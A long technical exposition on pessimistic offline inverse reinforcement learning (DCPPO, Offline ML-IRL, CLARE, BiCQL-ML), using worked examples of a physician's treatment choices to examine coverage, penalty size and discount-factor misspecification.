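The proof also shows that Ṽ(s₁), which the algorithm already computes, is a lower bound on the true value of the learned policy, so the analyst can report it as one. If Ṽ(s₁) exceeds a reliable upper estimate of the physician's own undiscounted total, the analyst has grounds to expect an improvement, provided the penalty is valid.

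### Covering only the optimal policy

The bound contains no penalties for treatments that the optimal policy would not use. A bad treatment with little data has a large Γ, so the planner avoids it, which does not lower the policy's value. A greedy planner ignores Γ and can choose a bad treatment that looks good only because there is little data on it, which is why earlier theory usually assumed enough data on every action in every state.

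If every treatment has a deterministic outcome, the optimal policy follows one path from a given first chart. With 99 records at each of the eight visits on that path, and β = λ = 1, the bound is 2 × 8 × 0.10 = 1.6 out of a possible 8. The bound is the same whether those records make up most of the physician's decisions or a tenth of them. If she usually chose worse treatments, the learned policy can do better than she did, as long as the better ones occur often enough.

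Li and colleagues state single-policy coverage as a matrix inequality:

Λ ≥ c · n · E*[φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ]

for some positive constant c. When each chart and treatment has its own feature, this means that a pair which the optimal policy would produce in a fraction q of patients must occur at least c · n · q times in the record. For example, with 1,000 patients, q = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the record needs 30 cases. The final bound is proportional to 1/√c, so coverage that is ten times thinner roughly triples it. Nobody can check c directly, because the optimal policy is unknown. An analyst can at least check how well the record covers the learned policy.

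Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on coverage. For any algorithm, there is a problem and a dataset for which the expected suboptimality is at least a constant times the sum of E*[‖φ(sₕ, aₕ)‖_Λ] over visits. The upper bound exceeds this by a factor of β. This is a worst-case result, so a less cautious planner might still do better for a particular clinic.

Their theorem also allows actions to be chosen in any way, even by someone who changed her methods as the data came in. DCPPO is less general because step one needs a single behaviour policy to estimate. If the physician's habits changed halfway through the record, step one would estimate a mixture of the old and new policies, and the reward in step two would be wrong.

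### Coverage when the person follows the softmax model

The softmax model gives every treatment a positive probability, so the physician would eventually reach any chart that another policy can reach. An unlimited record would therefore cover every policy, and gaps in coverage arise because the record is finite.

These gaps can still be large. With three treatments and values between 0 and 8, the least likely treatment at the first visit could have a probability of 0.02 per cent, and most sets of 1,000 visits would not contain it. However, coverage matters only for the optimal treatment, which a far-sighted physician is unlikely to avoid so strongly. If γ = 1, her value for the optimal treatment can be below her value for her favourite by at most the amount she would lose, on average, through mistakes at later visits. With three treatments, the softmax model limits this loss to about 0.46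 per visit, or 3.2 over the seven remaining visits, so the optimal treatment has a probability of at least about 2 per cent at the first visit. A completely short-sighted physician gives every treatment a probability of at least 15 per cent, because her values differ by no more than 1. Her record covers the treatments better, but it provides less information about which charts are good to be in.

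Charts that occur only after a long run of good decisions are a more serious problem. If the physician picks the optimal treatment half the time, she follows the optimal policy through all eight visits for about four patients in 1,000. Unless other treatment sequences lead to the same charts and add data, the planner has to judge the last visits from a handful of patients.

Real records can also have gaps that the model's assumptions don't allow for. If a physician never gives a certain drug to pregnant patients, the probability of that choice is zero, and more data from that physician will not fill the gap.

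### When the reward is itself an estimate

In the original algorithm, Γ has to cover only the error in estimating the immediate reward and the next value from observed outcomes. DCPPO's penalty must also cover the error that step two passes on. Li and colleagues bound the two parts separately and add them:

|r̂ − r| + |φ · ũ − E[Ṽ(s′)]| ≤ Γ

Both parts are multiples of ‖φ(s, a)‖_Λ, so a single penalty of that form can cover them. The multiplier for the next value is of order dH, ignoring logarithmic factors. The multiplier for the reward, from step two, is about e^H |A| times larger, or about 8,900 times larger with eight visits and three treatments. Li and colleagues therefore set β to a constant times H e^H |A| d √log(nH/δ), almost all of which covers uncertainty in the reward.

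Adding the two errors overstates their sum. Steps two and three regress on the same features with the same λ, so their sum is a single regression with the target

Q̂(s, a) + Ṽ(s′) − γV̂(s′)

This combined target is the physician's value for the treatment, plus the difference between what the planner can achieve afterwards and what she expected. If γ = 1 and the planner's later values equal hers, the target no longer depends on the next chart or varies with it by chance. A penalty based on this target could therefore be smaller, but the error in Q̂ would remain, and so would the exponential that comes with it.

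Theorem 4.3 of Li and colleagues puts these pieces together. If the features can represent the reward and the expected next values, and the record satisfies single-policy coverage, then with probability at least 1 − δ the suboptimality is at most

C · (1 + γ) |A| e^H d^(3/2) H² √log(dHn/δ) / √n

Two of the three factors of √d here come from β, and the third comes from spreading the data over d features. To see how the third arises, suppose each of d pairs has its own feature and the optimal policy produces pair j for a fraction qⱼ of patients. The average of ‖φ‖_Λ is then at most Σ qⱼ/√(c n qⱼ) = Σ √qⱼ/√(cn), which is at most √(d/(cn)). If the optimal policy uses only r independent combinations of features at each visit, the third factor is √r instead of √d.

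With observed rewards, Jin and colleagues obtain a rate of d^(3/2) H² √log(dHn/δ)/√n under the same kind of coverage. The rate with inferred rewards depends on n and d in the same way but is larger by a factor of (1 + γ)|A| e^H. Li and colleagues quote the observed-reward rate as dH²/√n, which holds when r is bounded. In an earlier workshop version, they give the theorem without the factor |A|.

With one feature and γ = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for the physician's problem falls below the trivial limit of 8 after 64 trajectories if rewards are observed, but only after about 20 billion if they are inferred. Adding a ninth visit multiplies the number of trajectories needed for the same bound by 1.6 with observed rewards and by 12 with inferred ones. The sharper argument for step one, using the Hellinger distance, would replace e^H with e^(H/2) here too and cut the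 number needed with inferred rewards by a factor of about 3,000, which would still leave millions.

In the kernel version, where K measures the similarity of two chart-and-treatment pairs, the penalty is

Γ(z) = β λ^(−1/2) √(K(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K_n + λI)⁻¹ k(z))

where z is a pair, k(z) lists its similarities to the recorded pairs, and K_n lists the recorded pairs' similarities to one another. The penalty is small for a pair that resembles many recorded ones. Li and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks as 1/√n, apart from logarithms, if the physician's policy is close to optimal and the kernel's eigenvalues either reach zero or fall exponentially. Eigenvalues that fall more slowly, in proportion to j^(−μ), give a slower rate that also depends on the number of measurements. With five measurements and the most favourable technical conditions, μ has to exceed about 5.6 before the bound shrinks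 at all. The factor e^H |A| appears in every case.

### An inconsistency at the anchor action

Two assumptions behind Theorem 4.3 conflict. In step one, Li and colleagues set every feature of the anchor action to zero, so that φ(s, a₀) = 0 in every state. For planning, they assume that the expected next value is linear in the same features:

E[V(s′) | s, a] = φ(s, a) · u

for every state, every action and every function V with values between 0 and H − h. For the anchor action, the right-hand side is always zero. But if V equals 1 in every state, the left-hand side is 1. The two assumptions are compatible only at the last visit, where no next value remains, or if the anchor ends the episode and everything after it counts as zero.

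As Li and colleagues remark, the ordinary linear Markov decision process satisfies the second assumption, but not with features that are zero at the anchor. Their example of a separate indicator for each state and action also breaks this condition, because the anchor's indicator equals 1 there. The workshop version contains both assumptions, and the latest revision, from July 2023, does not resolve the conflict between them.

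If an analyst implements the features literally, the planner treats keeping the dose as the end of treatment, with no reward, future value or penalty. In the earlier two-visit example, where keeping the dose led to chart A, the planner had the correct next value for the anchor. With zero features, the total for keeping falls from 0.80 to 0, and the planner raises the dose. Raising is the right choice there, but only by accident. If raising gave a reward of 0.7 at the seventh visit instead of 1, keeping would be better, by 0.80 to 0.70, but the planner would compute 0.15 for raising and 0 for keeping, and would still raise the dose.

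One repair uses ordinary features ψ(s, a), which do not vanish at the anchor, for the next values, and the differences ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, a₀) for the logistic regression. The analyst must then restore the level of the values from the anchor's known reward, as described earlier, and give the anchor its own penalty. This should preserve the general argument, since the bound of twice the penalty holds for any valid Γ. However, Theorem 4.3 does not show that a particular β makes the new penalty valid, and restoring the levels adds an error that its proof does not cover.

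### Choosing β in practice

The theoretical β is too large to be useful for planning. For the physician it is at least 72,000, so even a treatment with the highest possible estimate at the first visit would need about 80 million records to stay above zero after the penalty. With fewer records, the planner clips every treatment's estimate to zero and has to choose among ties. The theorem still holds, but any policy satisfies its bound.

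Jin and colleagues describe a Bayesian interpretation that gives a more practical scale for β. If the regression weights have a standard normal prior and each target has noise with a standard deviation of 1, then ‖φ(s, a)‖_Λ with λ = 1 is the posterior standard deviation of the fitted value, and β is the number of standard deviations to subtract. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, half the β gives about the same protection when m is large.

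This scale works for noise in the next charts but not for errors from step one. In the earlier example, the physician raised the dose 30 times and kept it 10 times. The factor for raising is 0.18, but the standard error of its value relative to keeping is 0.37, so β = 2 subtracts only one standard error. If she had kept the dose just once, the standard error would be about 1.0, but the factor would still be 0.18 because it depends on the records for raising, not on those for keeping, the anchor action. The theorem's β is large enough to cover the worst case. An analyst who uses a small β needs a penalty that reflects the anchor's count. One way to get it is to rerun all three steps on many random resamples of the patients and measure how much each estimated total varies.

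Cross-validation cannot choose β either, because the record contains no rewards for scoring the resulting policies. In *Optimizing pessimism in dynamic treatment regimes*, Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023) point out that nearly all pessimistic methods depend on such a parameter, and they propose a Bayesian approach for treatment decisions. A simpler safeguard is to plan with a range of values of β and see which recommendations change. In the two-action table, the recommendation switches at β = 0.5, so an analyst could tell a doctor that the choice depends on how much weight three patients deserve. As β becomes very large, a planner without clipping picks the treatment with the smallest penalty, which is whatever the physician did most often when every chart and treatment has ordinary features, and always the anchor when the planner uses DCPPO's features.

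Better statistics can also reduce the penalty. The survey *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares Hoeffding penalties, which are proportional to H/√m, with Bernstein penalties, which replace H with the estimated standard deviation of the sum of the reward and the next value. With H = 8, 100 records and a standard deviation of 0.5, the first formula gives 0.8 and the main term of the second gives 0.05. Jin and colleagues reduce β from order dH to order √d·H by using a separate group of trajectories for each visit, so that Ṽ is independent of the data in the next regression. Each regression then has only n/H trajectories, which multiplies the factor ‖φ‖_Λ by about √H, so splitting helps when there are more features than visits. In DCPPO, both improvements would shrink the small part of β and leave the reward's share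 unchanged.

### When caution costs too much

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that a pessimistic planner avoids treatments with few records even when they are good. The penalty reflects statistical uncertainty, so the planner's choice may not be the medically cautious one. For a patient with dangerously high blood pressure, a weak treatment with many records can have a higher penalised value than an emergency drug with only three.

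This drawback is partly avoidable. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Be Pessimistic Too Early*, object that standard pessimism in effect stops as soon as it reaches an uncertain region. Their planner uses a learned model to look several steps ahead before giving up on a path. They prove a lower bound on its performance that improves with the number of steps, and report gains on standard offline benchmarks. Knowledge of the problem can also make up for missing data. *A Tale of Two Cities* (2024) studies a seller whose records omit some prices. Because demand falls as prices rise, demand at the recorded prices limits what it can be at the missing ones. Within those limits, a pessimistic strategy and one the paper calls opportunistic both achieve the best possible rate of regret. In the clinic, an analyst might similarly assume that a higher dose never raises blood pressure, which would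 narrow the possible effects of doses the physician never tried.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They accept that conservatism makes sense when a policy will run unchanged. But many policies now keep learning after release, and an action that starts with almost no probability may be hard to recover later, even if a few trials would show that it works. They argue that offline learning should then produce a policy that remembers what has happened since release, keeps uncertain actions available and corrects itself. One way is to keep a probability distribution over all the environments that fit the recorded data and plan for the best average result, including the benefit of what the policy will learn as it runs.

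For example, suppose a known drug is worth 0.7 at every visit, and a new drug is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.3. A fixed policy should use the known drug, for a total of 5.6 over eight visits. A policy that can learn should try the new drug once and keep it only if it works, for an expected total of 6.2. If the new drug turns out worse, the total is 5.2, so trying it risks a loss of 0.4 for an average gain of 0.6. Whether a clinic should accept that risk for an individual patient is both an ethical and a statistical question. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive policies can remain averse to risk.

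Their argument is weaker when the reward comes from choices. In the example, one trial shows what the new drug is worth, but a trial in the physician's clinic shows only how the patient's chart changes, because nobody observes the reward. Trials would reduce the part of Γ that covers the next values. However, most of DCPPO's penalty covers the reward, and the clinic can reduce that part only by recording more of the physician's own choices.

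## The three steps on a small problem, with numbers

A problem with two decisions is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows how much the result depends on the discount factor the analyst assumes. A person starts in state S and either takes a small reward now or prepares for a larger one. Taking the small reward leads to D, where no action gives a reward. Preparing leads to G, where the person can harvest the larger reward or do nothing. The person is completely short-sighted (γ = 0) and follows the softmax model, and the analyst has 1,000 trajectories.

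| State | Action | True reward | Leads to | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | take | 0.5 | D | 622 |
| S | prepare (anchor) | 0 | G | 378 |
| G | harvest | 1 | end | 276 |
| G | do nothing (anchor) | 0 | end | 102 |
| D | either of two actions | 0 | end | 311 each |

The counts are the model's expected numbers, rounded, so luck plays almost no part in this record.

The best policy prepares and then harvests, for a total of 1. The person averages 0.587, and so would a perfect clone. Copying the person's most frequent action in each state means always taking, which is worse, for a total of 0.5. To beat this person, an analyst has to correct the short-sightedness as well as the randomness.

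### With the right discount factor

Step one turns the counts into log-odds against the anchors. In S, log(622/378) = 0.498, with a standard error of 0.065. In G, log(276/102) = 0.995, with a standard error of 0.116. In D the log-odds are zero. Since γ = 0, DCPPO's assumption about the anchors holds exactly.

Step two subtracts nothing, because a short-sighted person's action values equal the rewards. Ridge regression with λ = 1 then multiplies each value by m/(m + 1), which gives 0.497 for taking and 0.992 for harvesting.

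Step three plans backwards without discounting. Every action, including the anchors, has its own indicator feature, so the penalty at β = 1 is 1/√(m + 1).

| Action | Reward | Next value | Penalty | Penalised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harvest | 0.992 | none | 0.060 | 0.932 |
| do nothing | 0 | none | 0.099 | 0 (clipped) |
| take | 0.497 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.457 |
| prepare | 0 | 0.929 | 0.051 | 0.878 |

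The next value for "prepare" is the 0.932 from G, shrunk slightly by the second ridge regression. The planner prepares, then harvests, and earns a reward of 1. The analyst never sees a reward, but can compare the learned policy's penalised total, 0.878, with the person's average under the recovered rewards, 0.583. This comparison correctly indicates that the learned policy does better than the person.

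(With features of zero for the anchors, as in the linear version that Li and colleagues analyse, the total for "prepare" would be zero and the planner would take, even with the right γ.)

Pessimism does not contribute to this success, because a greedy planner would also prepare, by 0.99 to 0.50. The penalty of 0.060 is only about half a standard error of the value of harvesting. Subtracting two standard errors from that value would require a β of about 4, and preparing would still have the higher value, 0.54 to 0.34. The recommendation changes only when β reaches 6.9.

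The β in DCPPO's theorem is far larger, even for a problem this small, because the factor H e^H |A| alone is 30. With a β that large, the planner clips both totals in S to zero, and it would need about 18,000 trajectories to choose preparing.

### With the wrong discount factor

Now suppose the analyst allows negative rewards and assumes that the person looks ahead fully (γ = 1). Step one is unchanged, because the likelihood does not contain γ. The log-likelihood of the 2,000 recorded choices is −1,314.6 in both runs, and no test on held-out choices from the same situation could distinguish the two runs.

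The runs diverge in step two. The value of G, averaged over the person's own choices there, is 0.730 × 0.995 = 0.727. The analyst believes that the person anticipated this value but still prepared only 38 per cent of the time, and so concludes that preparing is unpleasant. Preparing is the anchor, so its action value is set to zero and its reward is 0 − 0.727, or about −0.73. The reward for taking stays at 0.497 because D has a value of zero.

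In step three, the penalised total for preparing is now −0.725 + 0.929 − 0.051 = 0.153, against 0.457 for taking. The planner chooses taking and earns 0.5, which is less than the person's 0.587. The analyst would not notice, because the person's average under the recovered rewards is only 0.309, so the learned policy appears to be a clear improvement. Errors in the recovered rewards will affect any comparison that uses them to score both policies.

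The negative reward for "prepare" is only a weak sign of error. If the person really had looked ahead with γ = 1, setting the anchor's action value to zero would have produced the same −0.73, and the planner would still have chosen correctly. The gap between the two rewards in S is more informative because it does not depend on where the analyst puts the zero. That gap is 1.22, and rewards between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so something must be wrong.

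Anchoring the reward instead of the action value, as Kang does, would not fix the second run. With the log-sum-exp as the state value, the reward for preparing is 0 and the reward for taking is 1.12, which hides the apparent dislike of preparing. Before penalties, taking scores 1.12 and preparing scores 1.00. With DCPPO's average as the state value, taking scores 0.23 higher than preparing under either anchor.

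One formula explains these results. Let γ be the person's discount factor and γ′ the analyst's. Without sampling error or penalties,

recovered advantage of preparing = true advantage + (γ − γ′) · [V(G) − V(D)]

where V is the person's state value. The true advantage is 0.5. With γ = 0, γ′ = 1 and V(G) − V(D) = 0.73, the recovered advantage is −0.23.

Setting γ′ too low can also do harm. The analyst then treats the person's anticipation of the harvest as a liking for preparing, and the planner counts the harvest a second time. Suppose taking gives a reward of 1, harvesting gives 0.8, and the person looks ahead fully, so taking is better by 0.2. An analyst who assumes γ′ = 0 recovers a reward of only 0.45 for taking, and the planner chooses to prepare.

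### How large an error in γ is too large?

Rerunning steps two and three on the 1,000 trajectories with several values of γ′ shows where the recommendation changes. The penalised total for taking is 0.46 at every value.

| Assumed γ′ | Reward for preparing | Penalised total for preparing | Planner's choice | True total earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 | prepare | 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.70 | prepare | 1 |
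| 0.5 | −0.36 | 0.52 | prepare | 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.54 | 0.33 | take | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.72 | 0.15 | take | 0.5 |

The recovered reward changes steadily with γ′, but the policy changes abruptly at γ′ = 0.58. The check on the size of the reward gap misses some failures. At γ′ = 0.6, the planner already makes the wrong choice, even though the gap of 0.93 is within the permitted range.

A moderate error in the discount factor γ is harmless here, which seems to conflict with a theorem in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Nearly all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. The theorem covers any model of behaviour that potential shaping leaves unchanged, in any environment where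 actions affect what happens next. If the assumed γ differs at all from the true one, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be within a distance of less than 0.5 from the true reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate had proved that a wrong γ can change which policies are optimal, but supposed that nearly correct values would give similar policies.

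Their explanation applies potential shaping to three states arranged much like S, G and an end state. Adding x to every reward in G and subtracting γx from the reward for preparing does not affect the choices of a person with discount factor γ, but it changes the value of preparing by (γ′ − γ)x for someone with discount factor γ′. If the two factors are 0.90 and 0.89, x = 100 shifts that value by 1, the full range of a single reward.

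In the small problem, the anchor in G prevents this by fixing the level of the rewards there, so an error of 0.01 in γ shifts the comparison by only 0.007. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results. But restricting individual rewards helps less when many decisions remain, because state values can then differ by far more than 1. If two states differ in value by 100, an error of 0.01 in γ again shifts the comparison by 1.

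A wrong noise scale does much less harm, since it only rescales the rewards. With pessimism, however, this rescaling can still change the policy, because the penalty does not scale with the rewards.

### What could have told the two runs apart

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) shows that a suitable exclusion restriction usually narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values. An exclusion restriction is an assumption that something affects what follows an action but not the action's immediate reward.

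For example, suppose the record also contains a second starting state, S′. The immediate rewards are the same as in S, but preparing leads to G only half the time and otherwise to D. The first run predicts that the person will take 62 per cent of the time in S′, as in S. The second run predicts 70 per cent, because preparing has a lower expected future reward in S′. With 1,000 starts in each state, the difference is about four standard errors. The analyst still has to be sure that the immediate reward for preparing is the same in both states.

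Known limits on the rewards can also narrow the range of possible γ. If the analyst knows that preparing has zero reward and that no reward exceeds 1, then the reward for taking, 0.498 + 0.727γ′, must be at most 1, so γ′ can be no higher than 0.69. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) develops a related idea for dynamic games, using restrictions on the shape of the payoff function.

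Demonstrations from a second person can also help. A far-sighted colleague with the same rewards would take only 44 per cent of the time in S. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. According to the paper, simple extensions of an existing method can give several experts the same discount factor, which removes the difference that makes the comparison useful.

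### With ten trajectories

A smaller record has ten trajectories: six take and four prepare, and of those four, three harvest and one does nothing. With γ back at its correct value of 0, the log-odds are 0.41 in S and 1.10 in G, close to the true values, but their standard errors have grown to 0.65 and 1.15. The table also includes a record of 100 trajectories, in which 62 take, 38 prepare and 28 harvest.

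| Trajectories | Penalty: take | Penalty: prepare | Penalty: harvest | Total: take | Total: prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 (−0.03 before clipping) | 0 (−0.19 before clipping) |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

With ten trajectories, the planner clips both totals to zero and has no basis for choosing between the actions. Software that breaks ties by picking the first action listed might choose "take" and earn 0.5. Software that breaks ties at random would average 0.75, because the planner still harvests whenever it reaches G. An analyst who sees only the final policy could mistake the result of a tie-break for a recommendation, so the output should include the totals before and after clipping.

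With this smaller record, the planner prepares when β is below 0.66, takes when β is between 0.66 and 0.92, and has a tie above 0.92. Taking wins in the middle range because preparing incurs its own penalty and most of the penalty for harvesting, while taking incurs only one penalty. Pessimism can therefore reproduce the person's short-sightedness when the record is small, because a plan whose reward comes later has more uncertain steps.

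The counts also need checking. In about a third of datasets of this size, everyone who reaches G harvests, so the estimate for harvesting stops at the limit the analyst set. Suppose all four people who prepared had harvested, and the limit is H = 2. The penalty for harvesting falls from 0.50 to 0.45 because there is one more example of it, and the total for preparing rises from 0 to 0.35. The planner makes the right choice, and that choice looks more certain, even though the dataset no longer contains any examples of the anchor action, against which the value of harvesting is measured.

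## Methods that build caution into reward learning

DCPPO applies its penalty only after it has recovered the reward. Methods that repeatedly guess a reward and compute the best policy for it need a planner while learning the reward.

Offline, such a method has to compute the policy in a model of the environment estimated from the record, and the model is unreliable where the record has little data. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a rarely used drug cures everybody. The best policy for almost any reward will then prescribe it. The physician rarely did, so the method assigns the drug a low reward, as if she disliked it. Several recent methods add caution inside the loop to try to keep such errors out of the reward.

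### A cautious planner inside the likelihood

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced offline maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (Offline ML-IRL) in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*. Unlike DCPPO, the method uses two separate datasets. One contains transitions, which show what followed each treatment and can come from any doctor in the clinic, good or bad. The other contains demonstrations by the expert whose aims the analyst wants to infer.

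The method fits a model of the transitions once and attaches a penalty Γ(s, a) that is larger where the model is less certain. For a candidate reward r, the action values are

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − Γ(s, a) + γ · Ê[V(s′) | s, a]

where Ê averages over the model's predictions and V is the log-sum-exp of Q. The policy is the softmax of Q, and the method looks for the reward whose policy makes the expert's actions most likely. The penalty is therefore part of the account of how the expert chose.

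Maximising this likelihood directly is awkward, because the expert's charts come from the real clinic and the values come from the model. By the softmax formula, the log-probability of an action is

r(s, a) − Γ(s, a) + γ · Ê[V(s′) | s, a] − V(s)

If we replace the predicted value of the next chart with the value of the chart that followed, the state values cancel along the trajectory, and the objective becomes the expert's discounted total of r − Γ, minus V at the first chart. Since V is the highest total of penalised reward and entropy achievable in the model, this is the min-max problem from step one with a penalty added. Zeng and colleagues prove that the replacement changes the objective by at most a constant times γ/(1 − γ) times the model's average error on the expert's charts and actions.

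The algorithm then repeats three moves:

1. Estimate the action values of the current policy in the model, and set the new policy to their softmax.
2. Draw one expert trajectory from the data and simulate one trajectory of the new policy in the model.
3. Adjust the reward's parameters to raise the total reward of the expert trajectory relative to the simulated one.

The policy takes only one step for each reward update, so the reward has to change slowly enough for the policy to keep up. With suitable step sizes, the average squared gradient after K rounds is of order 1/√K, plus a term for errors in estimating Q. If the reward is linear in known features, any point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum of the simplified objective.

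The statistical guarantee applies to finite sets of states and actions. To bring the likelihood within ε of its best possible value, the dataset needs a number of transitions proportional to N/((1 − γ)²ε²) for each state-action pair the expert visits, up to a logarithmic factor, where N is the number of states the expert visits. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The dataset does not need to cover state-action pairs the expert never visits.

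This guarantee concerns choice probabilities, like the policy half of Li and colleagues' Theorem 3.3. Kang credits the paper with a bound on the squared error of the reward, but none of the paper's three theorems gives one. The method also doesn't use an anchor action, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains when the reward function is flexible.

### Reward extrapolation error and CLARE

A flexible reward function fitted to a few expert charts can assign almost any reward to other charts. A planner then steers patients towards the charts where the assigned reward happens to be high. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this reward extrapolation error in *CLARE*. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem with estimated values, but the recorded rewards provide some correction.

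CLARE also combines expert data with lower-quality data and fits a model to all of it. It alternates between improving a policy in the model and updating the reward to reduce the loss

Z · E_model[r] − E_expert[r] − E_all[w · r] + Z · ψ(r)

The first term lowers the reward on whatever the policy does in simulation, and the second raises it on the expert's decisions. The third adjusts the reward on every recorded decision by a weight w(s, a), which Yue and colleagues write as β. Z is one plus the average weight. The last term discourages large rewards. The policy then maximises this reward plus entropy in the model. In practice, the algorithm also pulls the policy towards recorded actions, but Yue and colleagues claim no theoretical guarantee for this step.

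To choose the weights, they bound how far a policy's return can fall below the expert's. The bound has three parts:

- the model's average error on the states and actions the policy reaches, multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ)
- twice the distance between the policy's state-action frequencies in the model and the expert's recorded frequencies
- twice the distance between the expert's recorded frequencies and her true ones.

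The policy that minimises this bound imitates the expert except where the model is much less accurate than at its best. It avoids those decisions and makes the most predictable ones more often instead. The true model error is unknown, so the practical version estimates the error from an ensemble of neural networks. It compares the largest spread of next states that any network predicts with a user-chosen threshold.

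For example, suppose the record contains 100 visits by a specialist and 300 by other doctors. The model is uncertain about 20 of the specialist's visits and confident about 200 visits, made up of the specialist's other 80 and 120 by the other doctors. CLARE's rule removes the 20 uncertain visits from the behaviour it imitates and spreads their 20 per cent share equally over the 200 confident ones, so the target becomes 88 per cent specialist and 12 per cent other doctors. This makes planning safer but discards the specialist's unusual decisions, which may have been the best evidence of what she values.

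A stricter threshold discards more of the expert's decisions. The guarantee also compares the policy only with the expert, so it does not ensure that the policy will outperform her. *Reward Learning with Pessimism*, the algorithm in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), builds caution into the reward more directly. It subtracts an allowance from the estimated reward so that the result lies below the true reward with high probability.

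### Conservative values without a policy or a model

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, removes both the transition model and the explicit policy. The method builds on conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that lowers action values in general and raises those of recorded actions. Its loss is the squared Bellman error under the current reward, plus a positive multiple κ of

log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a), with the sum over all actions a′

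This expression equals −log π(a | s) by the softmax formula, so the conservative term is the behavioural cloning loss from step one. It lowers the value of actions the person never took, for the same reason that maximum likelihood does.

After updating Q, the method updates the reward. Park first describes this update as maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions, but then points out that the likelihood does not depend on the reward once Q is fixed. The paper therefore regresses the reward on Q(s, a) − γV(s′) instead. This is DCPPO's second step, with V computed as a log-sum-exp.

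If the reward function is flexible enough, each regression makes the average Bellman error zero for every recorded state and action, and only the cloning loss can then change Q. Suppose that at the last visit the physician raised the dose for 30 of 40 patients with the same chart and kept it for the other 10. With a separate value for each action and all values starting at zero, the loop converges to rewards of 0.27 for raising and −0.82 for keeping. The difference is log 3, as in step one, whatever the value of κ. If the values start at 1, the rewards are 1.27 and 0.18, because the method doesn't fix the overall level of the rewards and the starting values determine it.

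Adding a constant c to Q and (1 − γ)c to the reward leaves both losses unchanged. If the reward function can add a constant to its output, as ordinary neural networks can, there is therefore more than one solution. This contradicts the convergence proof's assumption that each round brings any two candidate rewards closer together, which would allow only one solution.

The cloning term also uses every recorded transition, so if the data include several doctors, the fitted values reflect a mix of their choices, which may differ from the expert's.

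### How a penalty can distort the reward

In a simple example, a short-sighted physician (γ = 0) changes the drug for 62 of 100 patients with the same chart and keeps the dose for the other 38. If keeping the dose is the anchor, with its reward and penalty set to zero, her choices imply a reward of 0.49 for changing the drug. The new drug's effects are hard to predict, so the analyst sets a penalty of 0.6 for switching to it. Ignoring sampling error and clipping, the result depends on where the analyst applies the penalty.

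| Where the penalty enters | Recovered reward for changing | Planner's total for changing | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the reward is fixed, as in DCPPO | 0.49 | −0.11 | keep |
| In the model of her choices, as in Offline ML-IRL | 1.09 | 0.49 | change |
| In the reward itself | −0.11 | −0.11 | keep |

In the second row, the reward has to rise by 0.6 to explain why she changed the drug so often despite the penalty. The planner then subtracts the same 0.6 and recovers her own values, so the caution has no effect on the policy. Planning with this reward but without the penalty will overvalue the drug.

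The inflated reward is correct if the physician's own worry about the drug's effects matched the penalty. Zeng and colleagues' guarantee that the fitted policy is close to the expert's relies on a similar assumption, that the expert's policy is optimal for some reward in the penalised model. But the penalty measures the uncertainty of the analyst's model, and the physician may know the drug well. The paper's example penalty is again the largest spread of next states predicted by any network in an ensemble. If a drug's effects vary between patients, that spread stays large, and the distortion remains however much data is collected.

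A penalty inside the loop can also correct the reward. If the model overestimates what follows the drug by 0.6, subtracting 0.6 cancels the error, and the physician's reluctance to use the drug no longer looks like dislike. The same penalty distorts the reward where the model is accurate. An analyst who knew where the model was too optimistic could correct it directly and would not need the penalty.

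The third row is a simplified version of what CLARE does. The recovered reward suggests that the physician dislikes changing the drug, although she did so for most patients. The reward alone isn't enough to tell how much of it reflects her preferences and how much reflects sparse data. Yue and colleagues trained a new agent in the real simulator with a reward from CLARE, and it learned more steadily than with the true reward, which they attribute to the learned reward penalising risks. The penalty helps with training, but it also suggests that the reward contains something besides the expert's aims.

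Kang argues that conservatism is "orthogonal to the underlying estimator" and could be added to any of these methods, including GLADIUS. DCPPO's planner can be run after GLADIUS, but the example shows that conservatism and the estimator are separable only while the penalty stays out of the equation that explains the person's choices. An analyst who wants to know what the physician valued should therefore estimate the reward first and apply caution afterwards, as DCPPO does. Putting caution inside the loop makes more sense for someone who mainly wants a policy and has to rely on a simulated model to fit the reward.

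### Results on simulated robots

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on simulated robots that run or hop in MuJoCo, where the true reward is largely forward speed. Many of the recordings come from D4RL, a public collection. In all the robot experiments described here, the demonstrators were trained agents or other programs, not people. D4RL's creators trained the running agents with soft actor-critic, which maximises reward plus entropy. Such an agent comes close to satisfying the softmax model by design, whereas a physician may not.

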